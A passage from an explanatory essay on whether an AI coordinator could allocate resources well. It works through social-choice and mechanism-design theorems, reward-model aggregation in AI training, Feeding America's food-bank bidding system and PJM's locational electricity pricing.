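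In 1955, John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding up individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses it to justify its own approach. Harsanyi showed that if society's preferences over risky prospects obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem does not supply the weights. An AI might estimate better than any official how much a lake matters to the people who fish there, but deciding how much their losses count against a farmer's is partly an ethical judgement.

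Multiplying the gains instead of adding them avoids the problem of scale. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach by bargaining, and suggests the product of everyone's gains as one measure of it. The products here are 40 for the dam, 90 for the canals and 24 for the lake. Doubling the plains' figures doubles all three products, so the canals still win. But gains have to be measured from a baseline, and a region that can do well without an agreement will bargain from a stronger position.

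### Why people have reason to misreport

Even with an agreed goal, the coordinator needs honest information. In the vote that starts with the dam against the canals, the lake wins if everyone votes honestly, and the lake is the highlands' last choice. If the highlands instead vote for the canals in the first round, the canals beat the dam and then the lake, so the highlands get their second choice.

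A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three options can win, people may rank them in any order, and the voting rule does not use chance, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof.

The theorem implies only that somebody could gain from lying in some situation. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may find manipulation harder when they do not know how others will vote or which rule will apply, but that nobody can guarantee they will lack this information. Publishing an AI coordinator's algorithm would help people hold the coordinator to account, but would also help them work out which lies would benefit them.

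### How payments can reward honesty

Money makes the problem easier. Suppose one unit of water is worth $10, $7 and $4 to three farms. In an auction that William Vickrey described in 1961, the farms submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, the first farm pays $7 and gains $3. A lower bid would not reduce its price, and a bid below $7 would lose the water. The second farm could win only by bidding above $10, and would then pay $10 for water it values at $7.

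Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to more complicated allocations. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each participant pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Suppose the river authority from the first section owns all the water and uses this rule. Without the lower town, the upper town could have 100 units, worth $5,000 to it. Under the 40–80 split, the upper town's water is worth $3,200, so the lower town pays the $1,800 difference.

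The lower town could previously gain $1,000 by claiming that its first unit was worth $180. The same lie would still get it 100 units, but the upper town's water would be worth only $1,800, so the lower town's payment would rise to $3,200. It would pay $1,400 more for water worth an extra $1,000, so it would do better to tell the truth.

A powerful computer would help, because the authority has to find the best allocation once with all the towns and again without each town in turn. If it finds only a roughly good allocation, towns may again gain by lying. The rule also assumes that the towns can afford the payments. The authority cannot simply refund the money, because a refund that depends on a town's own report changes that town's incentives.

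### One seller, one buyer and no outside money

The payments worked partly because the authority owned the water. Often somebody else owns it and can refuse to sell. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied the simplest case, with one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. In their model, both sides tell a coordinator what the object is worth to them, and the coordinator decides whether it changes hands and at what price. The model also covers ordinary haggling, because a coordinator could ask for honest reports and then carry out whatever outcome the two sides would have reached by haggling.

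Suppose a unit of water is worth s to the seller and b to the buyer. Each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own. Under a perfectly efficient rule, they would trade whenever b is greater than s. That happens half the time, with an average gain of 1/3, so the average gain over all cases is 1/6.

Now suppose that s is 0.5 and b is 0.8. To make honesty the best policy whatever the other side does, the coordinator can charge the buyer 0.5, the lowest report that would still have won the water. It can pay the seller 0.8, the highest report at which the water would still have sold. Neither side can improve its price by lying. But the coordinator pays out 0.3 more than it takes in, which is the entire gain from the trade. On average it loses:

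∫₀¹ (1 − t)t dt = 1/6

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other payments can achieve efficient, voluntary trade with a smaller subsidy, even if honesty only has to be the best reply to an honest partner. The subsidy equals all the gains from trade. More generally, if the two sides' ranges of possible values overlap and every value in each range is possible, no mechanism can be fully efficient, reward honesty, pay for itself and leave both sides willing to take part.

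The best rule that pays for itself has to turn down some good trades. If p(s, b) is the probability of trade, the rule must satisfy:

0 ≤ 2 ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (b − s − ½) p(s, b) ds db

In other words, b must exceed s by at least 1/2 on average in the trades that go ahead. This is because a seller can pretend that the water is worth more to it and a buyer can pretend that it is worth less. The rule has to leave each of them at least as well off as those pretences would. If every worthwhile trade went ahead, the average gap would be only 1/3. A coordinator can raise the average by trading only when the gap is at least d, which makes the average d + (1 − d)/3. This reaches 1/2 when d is 1/4, and the average gain is then:

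∫ t(1 − t) dt, from t = 1/4 to t = 1, which is 9/64

That is about 84% of 1/6. The coordinator refuses 7/16 of the worthwhile trades but loses only about 16% of the gains, because the trades it refuses are those with the smallest gains.

People can reach the same result without a coordinator. Suppose each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. As Myerson and Satterthwaite explain, this game has an equilibrium in which a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.5 asks for about 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 0.2. They trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, so the best AI coordinator could only match them. It could still help people who bargain badly, since the game also has much less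 efficient equilibria.

A coordinator that runs for profit does worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that a broker who controls the only channel for trade would allow a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The average gain from trade then falls from 9/64 to 1/12, half of which the broker keeps.

### How much people would have to communicate

Even honest people still have to tell the coordinator what it needs to know. In the 1970s Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, worked out the minimum amount of information that people must exchange. Their result covers an economy with n people and L goods, in which each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last and there are no externalities. Under some technical conditions, any procedure that always reaches a Pareto efficient allocation needs messages of at least n(L − 1)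 numbers. A competitive market needs only this minimum. For two towns that trade water for money, the minimum is two numbers, the price and the amount sold.

This supports Hayek's view that prices are an efficient way to communicate. But the count covers only stating and checking the final answer, not searching for the right price. An AI coordinator might search faster than a market, but it could not use shorter messages to state and check the answer.

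Messages can become far longer when goods are indivisible and people want them in combinations. For example, a farm might need pumping slots on both Monday and Thursday and have no use for only one. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal showed in 2006 that any procedure that finds an efficient allocation must also reveal prices that support it. In the worst case, this requires a price for every possible bundle. Thirty slots make about a billion bundles, and 100 make about 10³⁰.

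No auction, planner or AI could collect that many values, and no farmer could state them. Real preferences are usually much simpler than the worst case. An AI that had learned the common patterns could ask each farm a few well-chosen questions, which is a real advantage over asking for a billion values.

### Ways around the theorems

Some decisions don't allow every possible ranking. Suppose the regions are choosing the level of a reservoir, and each has an ideal level and prefers levels closer to it. Majority cycles then can't occur, and the median of the reported ideals is a strategy-proof choice. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings of a chatbot's answer. One person thinks it deserves 3 out of 10, and two others give it 6. If the system takes the average, an honest report produces 5, but the first person can lower the result to 4 by reporting 0. If the system takes the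 median, the result is 6 whether that person reports 3 or 0.

The median works less well when a decision has several linked parts, such as the reservoir's level and who pays for it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that rules that hold a separate vote on each decision an AI will face are strategy-proof if people's preferences have a suitable mathematical form. These votes don't measure how strongly people feel, so a narrow majority with weak preferences can overrule a minority with strong ones. Picking one person at random and following that person's wishes is also strategy-proof, but it could give the three regions a lake that the highlands barely want.

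Large markets reduce the problem of private information. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, studied a market in which traders misreport to move the price. With m buyers and m sellers, the misreports shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m, and the share of the gains from trade lost to them roughly in proportion to 1/m². A city with thousands of water users could therefore do very well with a simple auction, and an AI coordinator would have little to improve. The result does not help two towns sharing a river, because it depends on having many traders.

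A third party can also help if it is willing to lose money. According to core2learn's *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, an online copy of a textbook section, this is the only way a third party can fix the problem. In the example with one buyer and one seller, the subsidy of 1/6 raises the average gain by only about 0.026, from 9/64 to 1/6. The full subsidy does more harm than good if raising a dollar in taxes wastes more than about 16 cents.

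The theorem also assumes that the two values are independent. But a dry week raises the value of water to both towns, so each town's report is also evidence about the other's value. *Optimality versus Practicality in Market Design* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2013) compares a simple auction, which misses some gains from trade, with a mechanism designed for values that depend on each other. The designed mechanism can reward honesty and reach full efficiency, but designing it requires knowing what traders believe about one another. An AI could estimate those beliefs, but errors in its estimates would distort the payments.

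Changing who owns the water at the start can make efficient trade possible. Lecture notes from Ohio State University take the same example but give each side half of the unit. Both report a value, and whoever reports more buys the other half for a third of the higher report. This is fully efficient, rewards honesty and needs no subsidy. Neither side knows in advance whether it will buy or sell, so the temptation to exaggerate balances the temptation to understate.

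*Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) shows that when both sides have private information, even the most efficient mechanism can be biased towards leaving things as they are. This goes against the Coase theorem, which holds that private bargaining reaches an efficient result whoever owns the property at the start. A coordinator may therefore gain more from a good initial division of rights than from a better way of trading them.

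Finally, the coordinator could force people to take part. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found mechanisms that are efficient, need no subsidy and give each person a reason to be honest as long as the others are. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that some participants in these mechanisms may expect to end up worse off than if nobody had traded. A government can sometimes justify compulsion, as it does with taxes, but a coordinator that relies on it needs much more power than one that people are free to leave.

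### An AI that infers preferences instead of asking

An AI coordinator might be able to use sensors and records instead of asking people. If a farm cannot influence the data, its value is no longer private information and it has nothing to misreport. Soil sensors and weather records come close to meeting this condition, which gives an AI an advantage over an official who relies on questionnaires.

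Software agents might also prove facts about themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, model agents that can verifiably reveal private information on condition that the other agents' programs will respond in an agreed way. In the model, such agents can reach efficient outcomes even where the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would otherwise rule them out. The condition protects agents whose disclosures could be exploited, such as a country that may expose a weak point when it proves its army's strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that systems at the time could not do this.

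Most data about preferences come from behaviour that people can change. A town may use extra water to raise its future share, just as Soviet managers held back output to keep their targets low. A shopper might put off a purchase to keep an AI seller from concluding that it could raise the price.

Faking a need through behaviour usually costs more than lying about it on a form. To back up its false claim, the lower town would have to pour water on fields that hardly need it, and it would do so only if the wasted water cost less than the $1,000 a day it stood to gain. Inferring needs from behaviour can therefore deter small deceptions. But if the town does overwater its fields, it wastes water even before anyone acts on the deception, which a false report would not do.

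The theorems also apply to simulated negotiation. Levine and colleagues suggest that an AI could model each party's interests and work out what they would have agreed to, since bringing everyone together is slow and expensive. The models have to be based on what people have said or done, and people who can shape their own model have the same reasons to distort it as they would in a real negotiation.

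### How AI training already combines people's judgements

AI developers already combine conflicting preferences on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot. Developers train a "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under ideal conditions the reward model ranks answers in the same order as a version of the Borda count. Developers are therefore in effect using a voting rule, even if they think they are only measuring quality.

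Adding a near-copy of one option can change the result of a Borda count. If the three regions used this method, the dam, canals and lake would tie with three points each. If someone then added a slightly worse version of the dam, and every region ranked it just below the original, the dam would get six points, the lake five and the canals four. Chatbots produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in the training data can affect which answer wins. A coordinator that generated its own list of plans would have the same problem.

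Training a reward model can violate even Arrow's condition about unanimous preferences. The model scores every answer using the same limited set of features, so fitting most comparisons well can mean getting others wrong. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score answer B above answer A even when every person preferred A.

People can also distort the result deliberately. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that in the worst case one dishonest person can ruin the outcome of an existing training method by exaggerating a preference about something nobody else cares about. They then use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that strategy-proof training with k people cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. For example, a method that always obeys one person out of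 100 produces a very poor result if the other 99 want the opposite. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on medians that leaves only a small incentive to lie and improves with more people and more data, but it requires the different features of the AI's behaviour to vary independently.

Honest comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. An even split could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that two groups hold strong and opposite views. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss with a method's "distortion", which is the best average benefit that any policy could have given people, divided by the average benefit they actually get, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of what was possible.

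The distortion depends on a number, β, which describes how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. When β is 5, a person who sees the largest possible difference between two answers picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

For a β of 5, this is about 2.5. More reliable choices make things worse because mistakes reveal how strongly people feel. When people sometimes choose the worse answer, they do so more often if the difference between the answers is small.

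Gölz and colleagues found that standard training does worse than this limit when β is large, with distortion at least about twice as high. When developers also keep the chatbot close to its original version, as they usually do, distortion can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee by finding a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in an average comparison. For the three regions, that would mean giving each project a one-in-three chance. This would break the tie fairly, but a lottery is an odd way to make a decision like whether to build a dam.

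Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested a method that takes account of the groups a user belongs to, using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, the distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method achieves this lower distortion because it recommends different coffees to different people. A coordinator could do the same with food parcels or hours of electricity, but not with the one river and one project that the three regions have to share.

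## Food banks that replaced central assignment with bidding

Feeding America is a US charity network that passes surplus food from manufacturers and shops to about 200 regional food banks. Until 2005, its head office chose which food bank to offer each truckload. Since then, food banks have bid for the loads with an internal currency that is worthless anywhere else. This is a rare case of one organisation trying both methods on the same job. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the new system, later studied records from before and after the change.

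### The queue and what head office did not know

*How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the old system as a queue. Head office gave each food bank a "Goal Factor", which was roughly the number of poor people in its area compared with the national average. The food bank that had received the least food relative to its Goal Factor was first in line. When a donor offered a truckload, head office called that food bank, which had four to six hours to decide and would have to pay for transport. If it refused, the load was offered to the next in line, but still counted as food the first had received. Head office used this rule to discourage refusals, because donors were keen to clear their warehouses.

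As its designers intended, the queue gave a food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor about 1% more food by weight. But it counted a pound of potato chips the same as a pound of peanut butter. Head office supplied only about a quarter of the food that food banks handled and knew little about the rest, which came mostly from local donors. It offered potatoes to a food bank in Idaho that already had a warehouse full of them. Sutton's *How to actually feed America* describes how Susannah Morgan, a food bank director in Alaska, asked for frozen chicken for months before head office found some in Alabama.

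This was Hayek's knowledge problem on a small scale, and head office couldn't solve it by asking food banks what they needed. In Chicago Booth's *Market Forces Can Help Fill Food Banks*, Prendergast points out that if head office had asked who wanted a truckload of macaroni and cheese, everyone would have said yes. Charging real money would have discouraged false claims, but it would have favoured food banks in places where fundraising is easy.

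### How the Choice System works

A committee of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and University of Chicago academics spent more than a year designing a replacement, the Choice System. John Arnold, one of the directors, was sceptical. He told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," but later became one of the system's keenest users.

Each food bank received a starting budget of "shares" in proportion to its Goal Factor. Every weekday, a website lists the available truckloads, and food banks submit sealed bids by noon or 4 pm. The highest bidder gets the load and pays what it bid.

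This auction is not strategy-proof, because a food bank that expects little competition can gain by bidding less than the load is worth to it. Prendergast argued for Vickrey's second-price rule, but the committee preferred a rule that everyone would find clear. Prendergast's 2016 draft, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, argues that strategic bidding matters little with 210 food banks and a steady supply of similar loads. But Altmann's *Choice by Design* found an average of only 2.8 bidders per load between 2014 and 2017.

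At midnight, the system returns the shares spent that day to all the food banks in proportion to their Goal Factors. If they spent 10,000 shares, a food bank with 2% of the total Goal Factor gets 200, whether or not it bought anything. Feeding America adjusts the total number of shares as the weight of donated food changes, so past prices remain a useful guide. Food banks can save their shares, but one that accumulates 200,000 stops receiving more.

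Several rules help small food banks. They can bid jointly and split a truckload. They can also borrow shares without interest and repay the loan with at least half of the shares they later receive each night. About 11% of winning bids from 2008 to 2011 used credit. Sealed bids prevent larger food banks from assigning someone to watch the auction and outbid others at the last moment. A food bank could also ask a Feeding America employee to bid for it, but food banks did this only when a director was on holiday. They could ask a fairness committee for more shares, but the committee never met.

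Bids can go as low as −2,000 shares for most goods, so a food bank can earn shares by collecting a load that nobody else wants. Food banks can also sell food from their own stocks and keep the winning bid, minus a 10% tax. The committee's reason for the tax was that a food bank with food to sell probably had more than enough.

### How two food banks can both gain

Suppose a valley food bank and a city food bank serve the same number of people, and Feeding America has ten truckloads of potatoes and two of cereal. Local farmers have already filled the valley food bank's warehouse with potatoes, so the food bank values a truckload of cereal as much as ten of potatoes. The city food bank is short of everything and values a truckload of cereal as much as three of potatoes. The queue would give each five truckloads of potatoes and one of cereal.

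Now give each food bank 100 shares, and assume that neither can influence prices, as if there were many food banks of each type. At 50 shares for cereal and 10 for potatoes, the valley buys all the cereal and the city buys all the potatoes. This table shows what each food bank's share is worth to it, measured in truckloads of potatoes:

| Method | Valley receives | Worth to valley | City receives | Worth to city |
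|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 5 potatoes, 1 cereal | 15 | 5 potatoes, 1 cereal | 8 |
| Bidding with 100 shares each | 2 cereal | 20 | 10 potatoes | 10 |
| Bidding with 300 shares for the valley and 100 for the city | 2 cereal, 2.5 potatoes | 22.5 | 7.5 potatoes | 7.5 |

With equal budgets, both food banks do better than under the queue, and neither has to tell head office what is in its warehouse. In the last row, the valley has three times as many shares, perhaps because it has wealthier supporters. Prices rise to about 133 shares for cereal and 13 for potatoes, and the city ends up worse off than under the queue. Both bidding results are Pareto efficient. Prices moved the food to where it was more useful, but the city gained only when budgets were equal.

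### What changed after 2005

Prendergast examined 64,570 auctions from 2005 to 2011 and found that a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. According to Sutton, the economists had guessed that cereal might be worth about six times as much as broccoli. Many food banks already had plenty of vegetables from local donors, and any more might have spoiled, so the high ratio does not mean that they dislike vegetables.

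Food banks also made very different choices. Prendergast classified those that bought more expensive food than average as "food rich" and those that bought less as "food poor". Compared with the equal mix they would have received under the queue, the food poor got 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food. The food rich got less of both, partly because they left more of their shares unspent. Prendergast could not see the food banks' stocks and inferred from their purchases which were rich or poor, so this is only indirect evidence that the food went where it was scarcest.

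The results by food bank size avoid this problem. Under the queue, a food bank with a 10% higher Goal Factor received about 10% more food. According to Prendergast's 2016 draft, it received only 4.3% more under the Choice System, because larger food banks bought better food or saved their shares. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), the published version, reports that small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition.

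The supply of food grew too, from 200–220 million pounds a year before the change to 350–370 million between 2006 and 2011. In its first seven months, the Choice System handled 192 million pounds, compared with about 140 million in the same part of a normal year. Faster collection may explain some of the increase. Food banks usually picked up donations within 12 hours, while a load could wait three days under the queue. But there was no comparison group, and Prendergast notes that some of this food would probably have reached charities anyway.

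Prendergast estimates that the reallocation made the food worth 21% more to food banks, or $115 million a year, and that shorter trips saved another $16 million. An earlier calculation, explained in the Chicago Booth essay, used the drop in bids with distance to convert shares into dollars. For example, if a food bank bids 16 shares less for a load 100 miles farther away, and each extra mile costs 80 cents, a share is worth $5. This exchange rate is uncertain. Prendergast found that bids fell by about 0.16 shares per mile, but Altmann put the average cost of a mile at 39 shares after including losing bids and allowing for food banks that bid below their true value or not at all.

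Altmann measured the gain in food rather than dollars. Altmann used 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017 to estimate each food bank's day-to-day needs, then simulated how well the old queue would have met them. The Choice System's advantage over the queue was equivalent to 32.7% more food, or about 105 tons a day, and on average 87.9% of food banks were better off. The comparison depends on Altmann's model, but it supports Prendergast's conclusion with more detailed data from a later period.

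### What equal budgets do not fix

Even when budgets reflect need, the highest bidder may not be the food bank that needs the load most. Altmann estimates that an extra share is worth up to four times as much to some food banks as to others. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) follows a Missouri food bank looking for baby formula after a government shutdown disrupted other supplies. It won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares, but a New York food bank bought the formula for 40,000, more than the Missouri food bank had. The New York food bank may have bid that much because it had more babies to feed or just because it had more shares to spend.

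Real money still matters because food banks pay for transport. Morgan's food bank would have had to spend $5,000 to ship one load of pickles to Alaska.

The case is also weak evidence for free markets in general. Head office still decides how to measure need, how many shares to issue and how low bids can go. It distributes food that others have already produced, so it avoids most of the questions that Soviet planners faced. Prendergast thinks the currency works partly because food arrives every day and the food banks expect to keep bidding for years, which gives them a reason to save. The currency would work less well for something people need once and urgently.

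The market has become less useful to some food banks. According to the Chicago Booth essay, discount shops now buy much of the surplus that manufacturers used to donate, so the quality of donations has fallen and some wealthier food banks have largely stopped bidding. Between 2007 and 2011, 17% of loads sold for zero shares or less. In Altmann's data for 2014 to 2017, which exclude fresh produce, 34% did.

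Sutton reports that Feeding America is considering posted prices instead of auctions. Posted prices would be simpler and faster, and an AI could adjust them much as Lange wanted his planning board to do. But if prices did not rise quickly enough in a sudden shortage, the food would go to whoever ordered first.

### Whether an AI with live stock data could do as well

Some of the improvement came from changes other than prices. Altmann simulated the changes one at a time and found that 16% of the gain came from offering each load to every food bank instead of only about ten. Another 36% came from letting food banks bid to show how much they wanted a load, and the remaining 48% from auctioning many loads at once, so that food banks could compare them before choosing. Head office could offer loads to everyone, and in batches, without a currency. But Altmann could not simulate batches without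 bids, so we don't know how much of the 48% batches alone would achieve.

A better formula would have helped only a little. The obvious improvement was to send large food banks less but better food, but Prendergast found that Goal Factor explained only about a third of the lasting differences in the quality of food that food banks bought.

Live data on food banks' stocks could help much more. Altmann attributes 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in bidding to changes in stocks. If that is right, an AI that could see every warehouse might predict most of what the bids reveal. However, Altmann inferred the stocks from the bids rather than observing them, so the 93% could include the effects of a broken freezer or a delivery promised by a local donor, which an AI that only counted boxes would miss. Even the food banks do not have all the data, because shops rarely tell them how much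 food to expect, according to the Brooklyn Eagle.

If an AI sent less food to full warehouses, food banks could gain by underreporting their stocks or moving food out early, much as Soviet managers hid materials. Food banks have no such reason to hide stock under the Choice System, because a full warehouse does not reduce their budgets. Getting food banks to agree to an AI system might also be hard, since the directors on the committee opposed even letting past purchases affect future budgets.

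These incentives matter less when one organisation owns all the food. Food Bank News describes a model that learned how to divide a truck's load among the pantries on its route. In one example, it held back some food at the early stops, which left 1,300 more items for two later pantries. The truck returned empty instead of bringing back 1,000 items.

Food banks would need to be able to refuse an AI's decisions, whatever data it had. Altmann simulated a system that assigned loads at random in proportion to need and let food banks refuse them only when their stocks were exceptionally high. Food banks did worse under this system than if they had received nothing from Feeding America, because they had to collect and store food they could not use. An AI would choose better than chance, but its mistakes would also be expensive if food banks could not refuse the loads.

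A good test would randomly assign truckloads to the auction, an AI with live stock data, or a simple system that offers loads in batches without bids. The third group would show how much of any gain came from batching rather than from the AI. Food banks could refuse or resell what they received, and researchers could compare refusals, resales, spoilage and transport costs. The trial would have to last long enough for food banks to learn how the AI used their stock data, with surprise warehouse checks to see whether they had started hiding food. Researchers can't learn this from past bids, because food banks had no reason to hide their stocks when they made those bids.

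## Electricity grids run by a central optimiser

Feeding America replaced central assignment with bidding, but many US electricity grids combine the two. Power plant owners submit offers, and a central computer works out which plants should run and the price of power at each location. These grids are the largest working example of central computation based on bids. PJM, the biggest US grid operator, says it serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC (PJM, 2026). It updates prices at more than 12,000 locations every five minutes, according to *Strengths and Weaknesses of the PJM Market Model* (Hogan, 2019).

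A grid needs a coordinator because supply has to match demand at every moment, and power sent from one place to another spreads over every parallel path between them. A private deal between a plant and a factory can therefore overload lines outside the direct route between them. Hogan concludes that a fully decentralised electricity market is impossible, so the only open questions are how the operator coordinates and what prices it charges.

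### From offers to prices

A day ahead, the operator forecasts demand for each hour, and plant owners state how much they could produce and at what price, including the cost of starting up. Software then looks for the cheapest set of plants that can meet demand without overloading any line. The plan must also keep the grid stable if a major line or plant suddenly fails. On the day, the operator adjusts the plan every few minutes as the weather changes or equipment breaks down.

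The full problem can have millions of variables and constraints, and operators don't solve it perfectly. Hogan describes a mixture of optimisation software and human judgement that comes close enough.

The same calculation produces a price for each location, which is the cost of supplying one more unit of power there. FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, divides this price into the cost of producing the power, the cost of energy lost on the way and the cost of congested lines. These local prices are shadow prices of the kind Kantorovich discovered, but people pay them.

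### Two places joined by one line

Suppose place A needs 100 megawatts (MW) and has a 500 MW plant that produces power for $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Place B needs 300 MW, and its own plant, which is large enough to supply all of that, costs $50 per MWh. The line between them carries at most 200 MW. If a and b are the amounts the two plants generate, the operator's problem is:

minimise 20a + 50b, subject to a + b = 400, a − 100 ≤ 200, a ≤ 500, and a, b ≥ 0

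The cheap plant should produce as much as the line allows, so A generates 300 MW and B generates 100 MW, at a cost of $11,000 an hour. One more MWh at A would cost $20. One more at B would cost $50, because the line is full and only B's own plant could supply it. The table shows how the answer depends on the line:

| Capacity of the line | A generates | B generates | Price at A | Price at B | Cost per hour |
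|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line | 100 MW | 300 MW | $20 | $50 | $17,000 |
| 200 MW | 300 MW | 100 MW | $20 | $50 | $11,000 |
| More than 300 MW | 400 MW | 0 MW | $20 | $20 | $8,000 |

Buyers pay the price where they take power, and plants receive the price where they deliver it, as Savitski (2019) explains in *LMPs for (Technically-Inclined) Dummies*. With the 200 MW line, customers pay $2,000 at A and $15,000 at B, while the plants receive $11,000. The line earns the remaining $6,000, or $30 for each of the 200 MWh it carries. That equals the saving compared with having no line. Customers at B pay $50 per MWh with or without the line, so they benefit only if some of its earnings reach them.

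PJM passes this money on through financial transmission rights. Someone who holds a right to 10 MW from A to B receives the price difference on 10 MW, here $300 an hour. A factory at B can then sign a long contract with the plant at A without worrying about congestion. The operator can always pay in full if the rights it has issued match what the lines can carry. For several years after 2009, PJM issued more rights than its lines could carry, and at one point holders received only 67% of what it owed them.

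In April 1997 PJM introduced a single price for the whole region, calculated as if lines had no limits, and the resulting problems showed the value of local prices. Suppose demand at B rises to 500 MW on a hot day. If the line had no limit, A's plant would run at its full 500 MW and B's plant would supply the last 100 MW, so the single price would be $50. But the line lets A's plant produce only 300 MW, leaving 200 MW idle. That power would cost $20 to produce, so the plant's owner can offer it to a customer at B for $40.

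PJM had to honour private deals like this until they endangered the grid, and this arrangement quickly failed on the first hot day. PJM switched to local prices a year later. Under those prices, the owner at A in the example would have to pay $30 to send each MWh to B, so the private deal would no longer be profitable.

### What changed when grids adopted central auctions

The best evidence on this reform is Cicala (2022), *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*. Across most of the United States in 1999, 98 local authorities decided which power plants ran. Many belonged to monopoly utilities, which relied on engineers' estimates of each plant's running costs. By 2012, 60 of the 98 had handed control to regional operators that ran auctions. Each area switched overnight, in one of 15 waves, so Cicala could compare the change there with simultaneous changes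 in areas that had not switched.

An area that starts importing power appears to save all the fuel it no longer burns, so Cicala measured how much areas gained by trading with each other separately from how much they spent on running expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle. Trade rose by 25% and the gains from it by 55%, while the cost of using the wrong plants fell by 16%. Together these changes cut production costs by about 5%, or $3–5 billion a year. Ignoring the cost of imported power would have put the saving at 8%.

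Texas showed no clear improvement, while New England had the largest increase in trade. The estimates cover only the first two years after each switch, so they leave out any effect on which plants companies later built. They also exclude pollution.

The old system and the new one both had a central dispatcher, so this was not a victory of markets over planning. The new centres covered larger areas and used bids. Comparing central computation with private trading is a closer test of whether it helps. Mansur and White (2008), in *Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets*, studied a large eastern region that moved from private deals to a central auction in 2004. They found that efficiency improved substantially and that the gains far exceeded the cost of the switch.

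One reason is that trades in opposite directions cancel out. If the line from A to B is full and someone at B sells 50 MW to someone at A, the line has room for another 50 MW from A. Two private traders would struggle to find that opportunity because it depends on everyone else's trades, but the optimiser processes all the trades together.

Lower operating costs do not guarantee lower bills. IEEE's *Power system economics* cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which competition reduced operating costs, but sellers with market power often charged so much that consumers paid more than they would have under regulated rates.

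### Start-up costs and sellers nobody can do without

Local prices work best when plants can produce any amount between zero and their maximum, but many plants are expensive to start. Suppose the plant at B has to start up for one busy hour, which costs $2,000 on top of its fuel. At a price of $50 per MWh, its owner recovers only the cost of the fuel and would rather keep the plant shut. A higher price would make the plant worth starting, but it would also overcharge customers for the rest of the electricity they buy at B.

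This is the same difficulty with fixed costs that linear programming could not handle in a national plan. Sometimes no set of prices makes every owner want to follow the best plan. PJM pays the owner the missing $2,000 separately, in what grid operators call an "uplift" payment, and spreads the cost over its customers. Such payments keep the plan workable, but they leave part of the cost out of the prices that investors look at.

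Dishonest offers are a bigger problem. The line can bring in only 200 MW of the 300 MW that B needs, so the plant at B has to supply the other 100 MW, whatever it charges. If its owner asked for $1,000 per MWh, the optimiser would still have to accept the offer, and customers at B would pay $300,000 an hour instead of $15,000.

To deal with this, PJM checks whether it could meet demand without a given supplier and its two largest rivals. If it could not, it can cap the supplier's offer at audited cost plus 10%, which would be $55 at B. This works because outsiders can estimate a plant's costs from its fuel and efficiency.

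An owner of several plants can also shut a cheap one to earn more from the rest. Cicala notes that if the owner falsely calls this maintenance, it looks the same in the cost data as real maintenance and differs only in intent. Soviet managers hid capacity too, but US grids have independent market monitors whose job is to look for such withholding. PJM's monitor has consistently found the energy market competitive, but by 2019 it had also consistently found that PJM's market for future capacity was not competitive.

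### Paying for plants before they are needed

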